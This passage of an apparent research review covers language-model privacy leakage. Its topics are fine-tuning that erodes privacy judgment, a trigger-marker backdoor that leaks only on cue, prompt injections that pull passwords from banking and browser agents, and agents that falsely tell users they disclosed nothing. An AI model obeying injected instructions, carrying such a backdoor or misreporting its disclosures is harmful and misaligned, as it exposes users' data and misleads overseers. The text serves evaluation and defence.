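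The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same models on one set or the other, then tested the copies on 493 PrivacyLens scenarios that require the model to choose the right action. The models that had learned to ask permission lost less than 1.5 percent of their original score. Those that had learned to decide for themselves lost an average of 70.2 percent, and GPT-4o mini lost 98.1 percent. Scores on CIMemories, the test of stored memories, changed in the same direction but much less, falling by an average of 15 percent.

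These percentages are relative to each model's original score. In absolute terms, the researchers report a fall from about 90 percent of scenarios correct to between 6 and 12 percent. The two sets of figures are not quite consistent, since a 98.1 percent loss from a score of 90 would leave less than 2, but both show a very large fall.

The models seem to have acquired a strong preference for disclosure, which is slightly different from losing their ability to reason about privacy norms, as the researchers describe it. When the researchers compared a safe option with a leaky one in their scenarios, the models chose correctly in only 6 to 12 percent of cases. A model that had merely lost its ability to tell the options apart would be right about half the time. The models may still be able to recognise the private information they disclose.

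Ordinary training data had a smaller effect. The table shows the loss on PrivacyLens after fine-tuning on several collections:

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details added | 28.5% | 24.2% |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
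| Computer code that prints its internal values | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems reduced privacy by only 1.7 percent, so fine-tuning does not always damage privacy much. The researchers think the harmful datasets all teach a model to treat whatever is in its context as available for use. The code dataset is the most surprising example because it contains no conversations. Its print statements show programmers the values a program is working with, and the models may have generalized from displaying these values to displaying personal data. The researchers did not test this hypothesis separately.

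Standard safety tests would not have detected the damage. Fine-tuning on emotional and customer support conversations changed the models' scores by at most 2 percent on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out openly malicious tasks. Refusing malicious requests and judging whether a disclosure suits its setting thus appear to be partly separate abilities, and training can damage one without damaging the other.

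This separation could help explain why models protect some categories better than others. If a request for a stranger's password triggers the same caution as other malicious requests, that caution might survive further training that makes the model careless about bookings and preferences. But *Privacy Collapse* doesn't report results by type of data, so it can't confirm this. Researchers could check by repeating the experiment with equal numbers of passwords, identity numbers, diagnoses, bookings and preferences in otherwise identical scenarios.

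The researchers also examined the internal processing of Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate after each layer which answer the model favours. In the original model, the preference for the safe option appeared only in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the two options remained nearly level through most of the network, and the last layers favoured disclosure.

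They then compared the internal patterns that separate safe answers from leaky ones in the two versions of the model, using a measure that is 1 when two patterns point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. For common-sense questions, the patterns stayed close in every layer. For privacy, they moved apart in the late layers, and the measure fell to −0.75 in the last one. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning damages privacy selectively, but they used only 50 scenarios and one small model, and common sense is an easy comparison because nothing in the fine-tuning discouraged it.

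Comparing privacy refusals with other kinds of refusal would be more useful. In 2024, Andy Arditi and others studied 13 open chat models and found that a single direction in each model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused. Removing that direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Neither that study nor *Privacy Collapse* tested whether privacy refusals use the same direction as other refusals. If refusals to disclose passwords use the same direction as refusals to help with weapons, safety training probably protects passwords through a general response to harmful requests. If withholding a colleague's medical appointment uses a different direction, the separation that *Privacy Collapse* found in behaviour would also exist inside the model.

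The damage can be reduced. Removing the tenth of the emotional conversations that seemed most harmful lowered GPT-4o mini's loss from 24.3 to 14.9 percent and GPT-4.1 mini's from 20.4 to 11.1 percent. These conversations tended to contain long first-person accounts of feelings and experiences, with sympathetic replies from the assistant. Mixing the artificial examples half and half with those in which the assistant asks permission cut GPT-4o mini's loss from 98.1 percent to a still severe 65 percent.

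Putting up to 256 examples of the more independent behaviour into a model's context, without fine-tuning it, had no significant effect. So a company that fine-tunes a model for its own work needs to test privacy again afterwards, even if the fine-tuning data contains nothing private, because the original developer's results apply to different weights.

The researchers also trained models to behave independently only when a request opened with a certain marker. These models leaked much more private data when the marker was present but protected it normally otherwise. A supplier of a fine-tuned model could hide this behavior, and a buyer who tested the model without the marker would find nothing wrong.

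### Rival explanations

Models may have learned to associate passwords with danger before any safety training, by learning to continue web text that often warns against sharing passwords but rarely against sharing a preference for aisle seats. Public attitudes probably shape this association too, since people who consider passwords highly sensitive wrote much of the text. But pre-training text also includes passwords that people disclosed, such as in leaked files and careless posts on programming forums, so it is uncertain how cautious a model would be at the end of pre-training.

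The format of the data might also matter. Card numbers usually have 16 digits, and American Social Security numbers have nine in a standard grouping, so a model can recognise either without a label. Preferences have no fixed format, but neither do passwords, which models often protect. Format could therefore help explain the low leakage of official numbers, but it can't explain the whole pattern.

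Usefulness to the task is a stronger alternative explanation in ordinary office work. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that relevance largely determines what an agent includes, so it may leave a card number out of a status report because the number is irrelevant, not because it is sensitive. Usefulness can't explain the banking refusals as easily, because the injected instruction asked for the password outright. If the agent was following that instruction, the password was as relevant as the account balance.

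Outside filters are programs that check a model's answers or actions and can block them. A model may output a card number that a filter blocks before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) mentions real-time safeguards that may block or limit some outputs. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before the company's always-on agents act. Neither document shows that these checks treat passwords differently from preferences, but a filter that looks for 16-digit numbers would protect card numbers more than preferences.

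The wording of the banking refusals suggests that the model probably wrote them itself, without a filter. In one reply, the assistant gave the account balance and then explained why it would not give the password. A filter that blocked the whole message would also have removed the balance, and one that deleted only the password would not have written a relevant explanation. In Jarin and colleagues' audit of commercial assistants, however, facts were often missing without any explanation, so a filter, the memory system or the model could have been responsible.

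These explanations can also work together. Pre-training might give a model a mild association between passwords and danger, safety training might strengthen it, and leakage might fall further because passwords are of little use in most emails. The low leakage rates in office tasks and the refusals in the banking study may have different causes, even for the same model and password.

### A test to separate the explanations

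A suitable test would change one possible cause at a time while everything else stayed the same. It could start with a set of ordinary tasks in which an agent writes a message to someone, and a file in its context contains one private item. Researchers would then make several versions of each task:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Training | The same model before and after safety training |
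| Label | The file calls the same string of characters a "password" or a "login phrase" |
| Format | The password is a phrase in one version and a 16-digit number in another |
| Usefulness | The item is irrelevant to the message, would improve it, or is essential to it |
| Recipient | The account's owner, a colleague who may use the account, or a stranger |
| Filter | The product as sold, or the same model without outside checks |

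If a file calls a password a "booking reference", a model may disclose it because the label is misleading. Every version of the file should therefore state that the phrase opens the customer's bank account. A model that responds to the danger of disclosure will then protect the phrase under either label, while one that responds to the word "password" will protect it only when it has that label.

Researchers also need to make the sensitive and trivial items equally useful. For example, a customer might ask an agent to write to a technician about a fault in an online account. Researchers could put the account's password in the file in one version and its colour theme in another, and tell the agent in both that the technician needs the item to reproduce the fault. The proper action would still differ between the versions, because the technician could use a temporary log-in instead of the password.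 But the agent could no longer omit the password merely because it seemed irrelevant.

Comparing training stages is harder. Companies seldom release versions of their commercial models from before safety training. Some developers of open models publish both the pre-trained and the finished versions, and the Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its OLMo models from several stages in between. A model that has only been pre-trained doesn't follow instructions reliably, so a low leakage rate might mean only that it failed to write the email. Researchers could instead give every version the same half-written email and measure the probability each assigns to the private item as the next words. This would make the versions easier to compare, although it tests a narrower behaviour than a full task.

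Besides safety training, the finished version has also been trained to follow instructions, use tools and write in a helpful style, any of which could change what it discloses. For the cleanest comparison, researchers could follow the example of *Privacy Collapse* and train two copies of one model on data that differ only in whether they include examples of privacy refusals. They could train a third copy on refusals balanced by requests from people entitled to the data, to test whether this kind of training teaches a model to judge whether a recipient is entitled to it.

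Each explanation predicts a different result:

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety training teaches a reaction to words | The password is safer only after privacy refusals, and only under its usual label |
| Safety training teaches judgment about recipients | After this training, the owner gets the password and a stranger doesn't, under either label |
| General training creates the association | The password is already safer before safety training |
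| Format | The 16-digit version is safer than the phrase, whatever the label |
| Low usefulness | The gap between the password and the colour theme disappears when both are equally useful |
| Outside filter | The gap disappears when the filter is off |

Suppose a finished model sent the item to a stranger in 4 percent of tasks when the file called it a password and in 31 percent when the file called it a login phrase, while a copy trained without the privacy refusals sent it in 30 and 33 percent. The refusals would have reduced leakage by 26 percentage points for "password" and by 2 points for "login phrase", so the model would have learned mainly to react to the word "password". If the finished model had instead leaked the item in 4 and 6 percent of tasks, the refusals would have taught it something more general about what the item could do.

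The test would need about 290 independent tasks in each of the two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between leakage rates of 20 and 30 percent at the usual level of statistical confidence. Running the same tasks in both versions would usually reduce that number.

People buying an assistant usually can't compare training stages or turn off the filters, but they can test copies of their own tasks with invented data, changing the item's label, format, recipient and usefulness. For example, a clinic could check whether its assistant withholds a diagnosis both when it appears under the heading "Diagnosis" and when it appears in an ordinary sentence about why an appointment was moved. If the assistant withholds only the first, the clinic will know that the protection depends on how its staff write their notes.

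## Testing whether injected instructions weaken a model's caution

An agent that leaves passwords out of ordinary emails may still send one when an outsider's hidden instructions ask for it. Researchers can test this by injecting several requests that differ only in the data they name. Alizadeh and colleagues did so in June 2025 with their fictitious banking assistant. Most models refused to send a password when the attacker asked for nothing else, but some sent it when the attacker also asked for less sensitive items. The evidence for these refusals is strong for the models in the study, but the evidence that requesting other items weakens them comes from very few leaks.

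### The banking experiment

The researchers used a simulated bank from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The bank has 11 tools and 16 customer tasks, such as paying a bill or changing an address. While the agent worked on a task, one of its tools returned material containing an injected instruction to email personal data to an outside address before finishing the task. The instruction was written as an urgent note from the customer. The attacker controlled the returned material but could not change the customer's request or the agent's standing instructions.

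The researchers wrote four versions of the instruction:

| Version | Data requested |
|---|---|
| No password | Account balance and address |
| Password alone | Password |
| Password with one other item | Account balance and password |
| Password with two other items | Account balance, password and address |

The test paired each of 16 tasks with each of four requests, giving 64 runs for each of six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3 and Llama-4. Developers have since replaced all six with newer models.

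The attack's success also depended on the note's wording. Naming both the customer and the model correctly raised the success rate from 12.7 to 16.8 percent, while getting either name wrong lowered it to 11.1 percent. Choosing the best of four phrasings for each task added another 2.5 percentage points. The results therefore describe one style of attack, and a more skilful attacker might have succeeded more often.

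### Success rates for the four requests

The attack success rate over the four requests averaged about 20 percent for most models and 40 percent for Llama-4, but it varied widely by request. The request without a password succeeded in 93 percent of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55 percent with Llama-4. The request for the password alone failed every time with every model except Llama-4. A model that complied with one request in 93 percent of tasks, and never with the other three, would average only 23 percent.

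Asking for other items along with the password raised the attack success rate for most models. Some of that increase comes from the scoring, which counts any leaked item as a success. For example, a model that never sent the password but sent the balance in 30 percent of tasks would score zero when asked for the password alone and 30 percent when asked for both.

Asking for a password also seems to have made the models more cautious about the whole request, including the other items. The request for just a balance and an address was the most successful of the four, especially with Claude. Adding a password to it lowered the success rate. If the password had not affected how the models treated the other two items, the longer request would have succeeded at least as often as the shorter one. An evaluator who only tests requests that include a password will therefore underestimate how easily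 an address or a balance can leak.

### Counting only passwords

To see whether the other items weakened models' caution about the password itself, Alizadeh and colleagues counted only the runs in which the password leaked:

| Request | Models that leaked the password |
|---|---|
| Password alone | Llama-4 |
| Password with one other item | GPT-3.5 in 3 of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama-4 in 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
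| Password with two other items | All except GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |

The number of models that leaked the password rose from one to two to four as the attacker asked for more items. Within each model, however, the effect did not grow steadily. GPT-3.5 leaked the password when the attacker asked for one other item but not for two others. The password's position also changed, from last in the two-item request to the middle of the three-item request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the number of items.

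### How much 16 tasks can show

With 16 tasks, a single leak changes the rate by 6.25 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying leakage rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. The Wilson interval works well for small samples and for counts of zero. For a share *p* of *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

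GPT-3.5 leaked in three of 16 tasks, so *p* is 0.1875 and the formula gives (0.308 ± 0.226) ÷ 1.24, or about 7 to 43 percent. When there are no leaks, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which for 16 tasks is 3.84 ÷ 19.84, or about 19 percent.

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no password | 93%, or about 15 of 16 | 72% to 99% |
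| GPT-3.5, password with one other item | 3 of 16 | 7% to 43% |
| Llama-4, password with one other item | 2 of 16 | 3% to 36% |
| Any model that never leaked | 0 of 16 | 0% to 19% |

Claude's results for the request without a password and for the password alone are far apart even allowing for this uncertainty, which is strong evidence that Claude treated the two differently.

GPT-3.5's results are much less informative, because the intervals for three leaks and for none overlap widely. If the second additional item made no difference, each of the three leaks would be equally likely to occur with one additional item or with two, and all three would occur under the same request a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25). The apparent fall in GPT-3.5's leakage could therefore easily be chance, and so could a rise from no leaks to one or two in another model.

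The study's margins of error are too narrow. It reports an attack success rate of 7.8 percent for GPT-4o over the four requests, plus or minus 0.2 points. That is five successes in 64 runs, for which the Wilson interval is about 3 to 17 percent. The real uncertainty is probably greater still, because the Wilson formula treats the tasks as independent, and all 16 involved the same bank and similar injected wording.

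Evaluators can use the same formula to choose the number of tasks in a test. If they see no leaks, they need at least 73 independent tasks to put the upper end of the interval below 5 percent, and at least 381 to put it below 1 percent.

### More tasks and more types of data

Alizadeh and colleagues then used language models to help write 32 more banking tasks, for a total of 48 tasks in nine categories of service. With the original four requests, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 11.4 percent of 192 runs, although some of the defences they tried brought this rate close to zero.

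They also repeated the experiment with a wider range of data, which they divided into two lists:

| High sensitivity | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Password | Date of birth |
| Social Security number | Gender |
| Passport number | Marital status |
| Credit card number | Citizenship |
| Card number | Occupation |
| Card security code | Email address |
| Security question and answer | Account ID |
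| National identity number | Account balance |
| Phone number | Education level |

Each request contained randomly chosen items from these lists, in the same combinations as the original four requests: two low-sensitivity items, one high-sensitivity item alone, or one high-sensitivity item with one or two low-sensitivity ones. The results were similar. Highly sensitive items tended to leak more often in combined requests than alone, but at a lower rate than the attack's overall success rate. This suggests that the models' caution was not limited to the word "password".

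The results combine all the items in each list, so they can't show whether passport numbers were safer than phone numbers. Payment cards account for three of the nine high-sensitivity entries and passwords for only one, so if every entry was equally likely to appear, cards were requested three times as often as passwords. Neither list includes the home address, which was in the original requests. The researchers also sorted the items by their own judgement. They put the account balance among the less sensitive items, although people in Britain rated income level, a similar category, as highly sensitive.

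The scoring may have exaggerated leakage of the less sensitive items. In the researchers' outline of their code, an item counts as leaked if its value appears in the agent's reply or in the record of its tool calls. But the reply goes to the customer, and one of the 48 tasks is to look up the customer's balance. If the final code followed this outline, an agent that correctly answered the customer and ignored the attacker could still have counted as leaking the balance.

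### Why additional items might weaken a refusal

Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the additional items dilute the cue that makes a model refuse. A request for only a password consists almost entirely of that cue. When a request covers three items, most of its words are about ordinary account details, so the model may be less likely to refuse.

They did not test this explanation. A suitable test would keep the password in the same position and replace the other items with harmless text of the same length, such as an instruction to add the date and a greeting. If the password leaked just as often, the extra words would be enough to explain the effect, but if it leaked only alongside other personal data, that data would be contributing to the leak.

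A model may also comply partially, carrying out the part of an instruction that seems acceptable and refusing the rest. This describes many replies in the banking study, in which the agent disclosed the balance but not the password. It doesn't explain why the password sometimes leaked too. Perhaps an agent that has already started an email to the outsider is more likely to include one more item, but the study did not test this.

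*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour with fake websites. After an agent entered a user's log-in details on a fake page, it also filled in a second page asking for identity and financial information. This is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't test whether agents would have refused the second page if they had seen it first.

### Requests that resemble the user's task

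A model may be less cautious about an injected request that looks like the next step in the user's task. Alizadeh and colleagues favour this explanation for why the attack's success rate varied across their nine categories of banking task. The attack succeeded more often when the customer was asking about an account, changing a profile or dealing with security alerts, and less often when the customer was making a payment or reviewing transactions. The first three tasks involve looking up or confirming personal data, which the attacker also wanted.

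The pattern does not fit the explanation very well, because many of the transaction tasks also involve looking up data, such as the customer's spending in a given month. Each category has only five to seven tasks, or 20 to 28 runs, so one success changes its rate by four or five percentage points. The agent may also have had more personal data in its context when answering a question about an account than when paying a bill. A better test would keep the available data the same and change only the customer's request.

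Ahmed and colleagues offer a closer comparison and use newer models. They gave seven models the account details of invented users, including passwords, identity records, and financial and medical information. In one setting, the user asked the agent to log in to a service and gave it the address of a fake or insecure page. In the other, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox, and one of the emails requested a log-in. The second setting is a form of prompt injection because the request came from the email. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent submitted the user's data.

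| Model | Leaked when the user requested a log-in | Leaked while sorting email | Genuine requests not completed while sorting email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
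| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked much less when logging in was not part of the user's request. However, the agents also ignored or declined many genuine emails, so they may have been reluctant to log in at all rather than better at recognising fakes. Opus 4.8, for example, failed to complete 88.3 percent of the genuine requests it found in the inbox, compared with 6.6 percent when the user asked for the log-in directly.

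These rates are averages over runs with different amounts of safety advice in the agent's instructions. In the first setting, every model's leakage rate was higher than its average when the instructions contained no advice, at 31.2 percent for Sonnet 5 and 83.3 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

The first page always asked for log-in details, so most of these leaks probably included a password. In the banking study, models almost always refused to email a password to an outsider who asked for nothing else, but in this study newer models often typed one into an outsider's website. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that a model's caution about passwords depends on whether the request looks like theft.

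Six of the seven models also leaked less when the user pressed the agent to log in quickly than when the user asked neutrally. Opus 4.8's rate fell from 44.3 to 25.0 percent, and it still completed all the genuine log-ins under pressure. Urgency may have made the agents check more carefully because it is a familiar sign of a scam.

The benchmark also counts it as a leak when an agent submits data to a page with the correct address but an unencrypted connection, which is one of its eight kinds of unsafe page. Sonnet 5 submitted data to 87.5 percent of these pages, and they account for more than half of its leaks in the first setting. Others may be able to intercept a password sent over such a connection, but the agent was on the right company's site. Sonnet 5's leakage rate on the other seven kinds of page was about 10 percent.

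### Requests that cite a real need

An outsider may also obtain data by citing someone else's real need for it. Ebead and colleagues studied this in simulated conversations where one model played a person with private information and another played someone asking for it. In one case, an online guitar class had been cancelled, and the school's billing office needed a student's bank details to send a refund. A second student, who had no part in the refund, asked the first which account they planned to use. The first student often replied with the full account number.

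The researchers compared four kinds of situation. The table adds up their results for four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and two versions of Gemini Flash) and shows how many of 36 conversations ended with the holder sharing the item:

| Situation | Social Security number | Bank account number | Home address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the item, and the asker has no relevant role | 5 | 5 | 5 |
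| Nobody needs it here, but the asker handles such data elsewhere | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| A real process needs it, but the asker is the wrong person | 14 | 20 | 25 |
| A real process needs it, and the asker is the right person | 36 | 36 | 36 |

A real need for the data made holders much more likely to share it with the wrong person. Across the three types of data, holders shared the item in 15 of 108 conversations when there was no need and the asker had no relevant role, and in 59 of 108 when a real process needed it.

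When the wrong person asked for an item that a real process needed, the models shared Social Security numbers least often of the three types of data and home addresses most often. This order did not hold for every model. Llama 4 Maverick shared each type in six of nine conversations, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview shared Social Security numbers in five and addresses in three. Each set of nine conversations covered only three situations run three times apiece, so these differences are weak evidence about the types of data.

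Ebead and colleagues also tested two items that the public rates as less sensitive, birth dates and marital status. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the holder, gave them to the wrong person in all six conversations where a real process needed them. It shared the three more sensitive items in 16 of 27 such conversations. But when nobody needed the birth date or marital status and the asker had no relevant role, it shared neither in any of six conversations.

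The researchers warn that the activities and roles also differed between situations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sensitivity. For the same reason, the increase in sharing when there is a real need may partly reflect other differences between the stories.

They tested the wording of the need separately, using the refund case. The holder gave the account number to the fellow student in all three conversations when the text stated the need plainly, in two of three when it cited the school's regulations, and in two of three when it stressed that the refund could not otherwise go ahead. Three conversations per version are too few to rank the versions, but they show that neither official language nor pressure was needed to obtain the number.

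The holder's instructions and background had large effects. In one version, the model considered what kind of person the holder was and how such a person would behave. In another, it listed the available options and chose the one that best served the holder's goal. When nobody needed the item but the asker handled such data elsewhere, Gemini 2.5 Flash shared it in 2 of 27 conversations with the first method and 15 of 27 with the second. In one of those 15, an irrigation consultant advising a farmer on sensors mentioned a possible grant and asked for the farmer's tax number. The model considered asking for clarification but decided that giving the number immediately would be more efficient.

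Giving the holder memories of being a trusting person had an even larger effect in the same situation. Holders with those memories shared Social Security numbers in all nine conversations, compared with none of nine without them. Sceptical memories reduced inappropriate sharing but also led holders to withhold the item from the right person in 5 of 27 conversations. The holder's disposition mattered less where a real process needed the item. In those cases, trusting holders shared it with the wrong person in 17 of 27 conversations and sceptical holders in 12.

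These conversations are indirect evidence of how agents respond to injected instructions. The models played people who controlled their own data and answered persuasive messages over several turns, whereas an agent usually handles someone else's data and may encounter a single hidden instruction. The researchers also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused to play the roles and called the scenarios social engineering, even when a university legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend.

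### Other injection results from 2026

Attacks on more recent models have obtained passwords and other credentials. *Bad Memory*, published in July 2026, tested malicious instructions in the files that agents use to store memories and preferences. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports these results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten trials for each goal:

| Attacker's goal | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Make the agent use a tool without permission | 100% |
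| Steal credentials | 80% |
| Make the agent recommend a particular brand | 10% |

Stealing credentials was much easier than influencing a recommendation, although it should have been harder if the model's caution simply increased with the seriousness of the harm. But the attacker used a different file for each goal, and the agent automatically loaded the one for credential theft, so the location of the instruction could explain the difference. The Wilson interval for eight successes in ten trials is also wide, at 49 to 94 percent.

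Commercial products have had similar problems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards. Such reports show that these attacks can work, but they don't give a leakage rate or a comparison with less sensitive data.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

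A low success rate per attempt can still leave many tasks open to attack. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, yet participants eventually succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the main results. The average includes beginners' failed experiments, while a determined attacker can keep using the version that works. But participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack.

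The competition's main results compare models, attack strategies and kinds of agent. The harmful actions ranged from hiding an important email to inserting a flaw into software, so the overall rates are weak evidence about personal data. Dziemian and colleagues chose actions related to the user's task but did not vary how closely the two were related, leaving that to future work. An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had a category for leaks of sensitive or private information, but it was too broad to show whether agents leaked passwords less often than addresses.

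The definition of success matters in newer tests too. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, ran 14,560 injection tests on an agent framework from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They scored every run twice, once with fixed rules and once with a language model as judge:

| Outcome | Fixed rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Full success | 5.6% | 5.3% |
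| Partial compliance | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Either | 7.6% | 12.6% |

The two methods give nearly the same results for full success but very different results for partial compliance. This difference matters for combined requests, where an agent that sends the balance but withholds the password has partially complied.

The attacker's goal made an even larger difference. As scored by a judge model, attacks fully succeeded in 35.7 percent of runs when the attacker only wanted certain text in the agent's answer, and in 2.5 percent when the attacker wanted an action such as sending an email or transferring money. Evaluators should therefore count values that appear in a reply to the user separately from values that the agent emails to an outsider. The outline of the scoring code in the banking study counted them together.

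Two benchmarks published in November 2026 cover the data itself in more detail. *ScamWorld* (2026) tests web agents against many kinds of online fraud, but puts log-ins, card data and one-time codes in a single category. *GapLeak* (2026) weights each category of disclosed data from 1 to 5 by sensitivity, and measures how much an agent discloses and how serious the disclosures are. It also compares ordinary and manipulated versions of a website for the same user request, which helps separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of the task. To find out whether agents are less likely to leak more sensitive data, a researcher would still need a separate leakage rate for each category, measured on requests that gave the agent equally good reasons to disclose the data.

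None of these 2026 figures isolates the effect of sensitivity, because they either combine several types of data or compare attacks that also differ in goal, wording or location. The closest recent result that separates types of data comes from Jarin and colleagues' audit of commercial assistants, in which Gemini's emails leaked identifiers less often than they leaked stored facts overall. That result covers one product, and the facts differed in more than sensitivity.

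An evaluator therefore can't assume that the pattern from the older banking study holds for a current agent. It is more useful to repeat the experiment with that agent, using enough tasks, counting each item separately and checking where each value went. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* reports that an injected instruction can make an agent pass on a Social Security number in encoded form, so the check also has to cover disguised values.

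## Checking for leaks when the model refuses

When a model refuses a direct request for a password, an evaluator learns only that this request failed. The password may still appear in a tool call, in the model's written reasoning or in the refusal itself. Ordinary answers that never mention a protected number can also contain enough statistical traces for an observer to infer it.

### Refusals that accompany a plain disclosure

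A model can reveal personal information while refusing to share it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports 895 trials with adversarial requests for a protected value in the model's context. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 trials, and in 27 of those the model quoted it while declining the request. A check that only looks for phrases such as "I can't share that" would mark all 27 as safe.

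An agent can also refuse a request in its text but carry it out with a tool. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models tools for reaching medical, financial and staff records. While calling the tool that fetched patient data, one model replied that it had to follow data protection rules. In some runs, the researchers told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Even in those runs, they found 219 cases of a refusal combined with a forbidden call.

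In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching versions of harmful requests, in chat and as agents with tools. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain part of the difference. The requests also covered harms other than leaks.

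Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) told models to use placeholders for private data in this reasoning, but the models included real data between 19 and 78 percent of the time. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3 and 49 percent of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning cut the share of Qwen3 8B's final answers that leaked from 55 to 42 percent, but 65 percent of its replies then contained a leak in the reasoning, the answer or both. A leak in the reasoning matters only if the wrong person can read it, for example in a log.

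Messages between agents can also leak protected data when the final output contains none. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found protected data in the final output of 27.2 percent of runs with several agents. Counting shared memory and messages between agents as well raised the figure to 68.9 percent. An evaluator who read only the final output would have wrongly passed 41.7 percent of the runs. The models tested are old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the benchmark counts any unnecessary sharing within the system as a leak, even if no outsider sees it.

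### Choices that reveal a fact

An agent can reveal a fact about its user by clicking on something. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested browser agents that learned such a fact on one website and then did a task on another. For example, an agent read that its user belonged to a trade union and then registered the user for a community event. The event's site offered registration through the union or without any organisation. Either option completed the task, but registering through the union would reveal the user's membership to the site's owner.

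Agents chose the option that matched the user's private fact in 61.1 percent of 7,630 sessions, even though the user had told them not to reveal other accounts or personal details to any website. In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing. One agent opened the guide for the user's subscription plan and said it had used the plan's name only "internally".

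The leakage score below is the difference, in percentage points, between how often agents chose the matching option when they knew the fact and when they did not:

| What the choice would reveal | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Personal attributes, account settings, links to particular documents or assignments | 72.8 to 95.6 |
| Sensitive affiliations, reading interests, sources of credit | 53.6 to 57.5 |
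| Which bank, health provider or other service the user has an account with | 2.6 to 13.9 |

Religious and union membership leaked in more than half of the sessions, although the GDPR gives both extra protection. The low scores for banks and health providers may reflect the user's instruction, which specifically mentioned other accounts. Connecting a health provider's records is also a more obvious disclosure than opening a help page. The scores therefore don't show that agents recognise health and financial facts as more sensitive.

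### Recovering a number from ordinary answers

A leak can go unnoticed in a full record of an agent's messages and clicks if no single answer reveals it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tested this by giving eight commercial models a random number and telling them never to reveal it. The researchers first asked each model for the number directly 20 times, and the models refused all 160 requests. The researchers then tried to recover the number from answers to harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers.

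In this method, an observer first puts known numbers in the context of the public version of the same model and collects its answers. The observer then trains a smaller model, called a decoder, to predict the number from the answers. Finally, the observer sends harmless requests to the assistant that holds the unknown number and gives the replies to the decoder. The observer sees only the text that any user would see.

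| Length of number | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | Whole number recovered every time on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| Four digits | Whole number recovered in 82% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| Eight digits | 41% of individual digits correct on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, showed no leakage at four digits or more.

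These are the best results from many combinations of request and decoder. The observer reached 82 percent on Opus 4.6 by recovering one digit at a time and asking for more numbers that began with the digits already found. With fixed requests, the rate was 44 percent. The two-digit results were also easier to achieve, because the decoder had trained on every value in the test. In the four-digit tests, the decoder had seen hardly any of the test values, so it must have learned a general relationship between the secret and the answers.

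### Suppression and the missing value

The researchers' proposed explanation is suppression, a model's avoidance of a protected value in its other outputs. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model emits the secret ÷ rate that chance would give).

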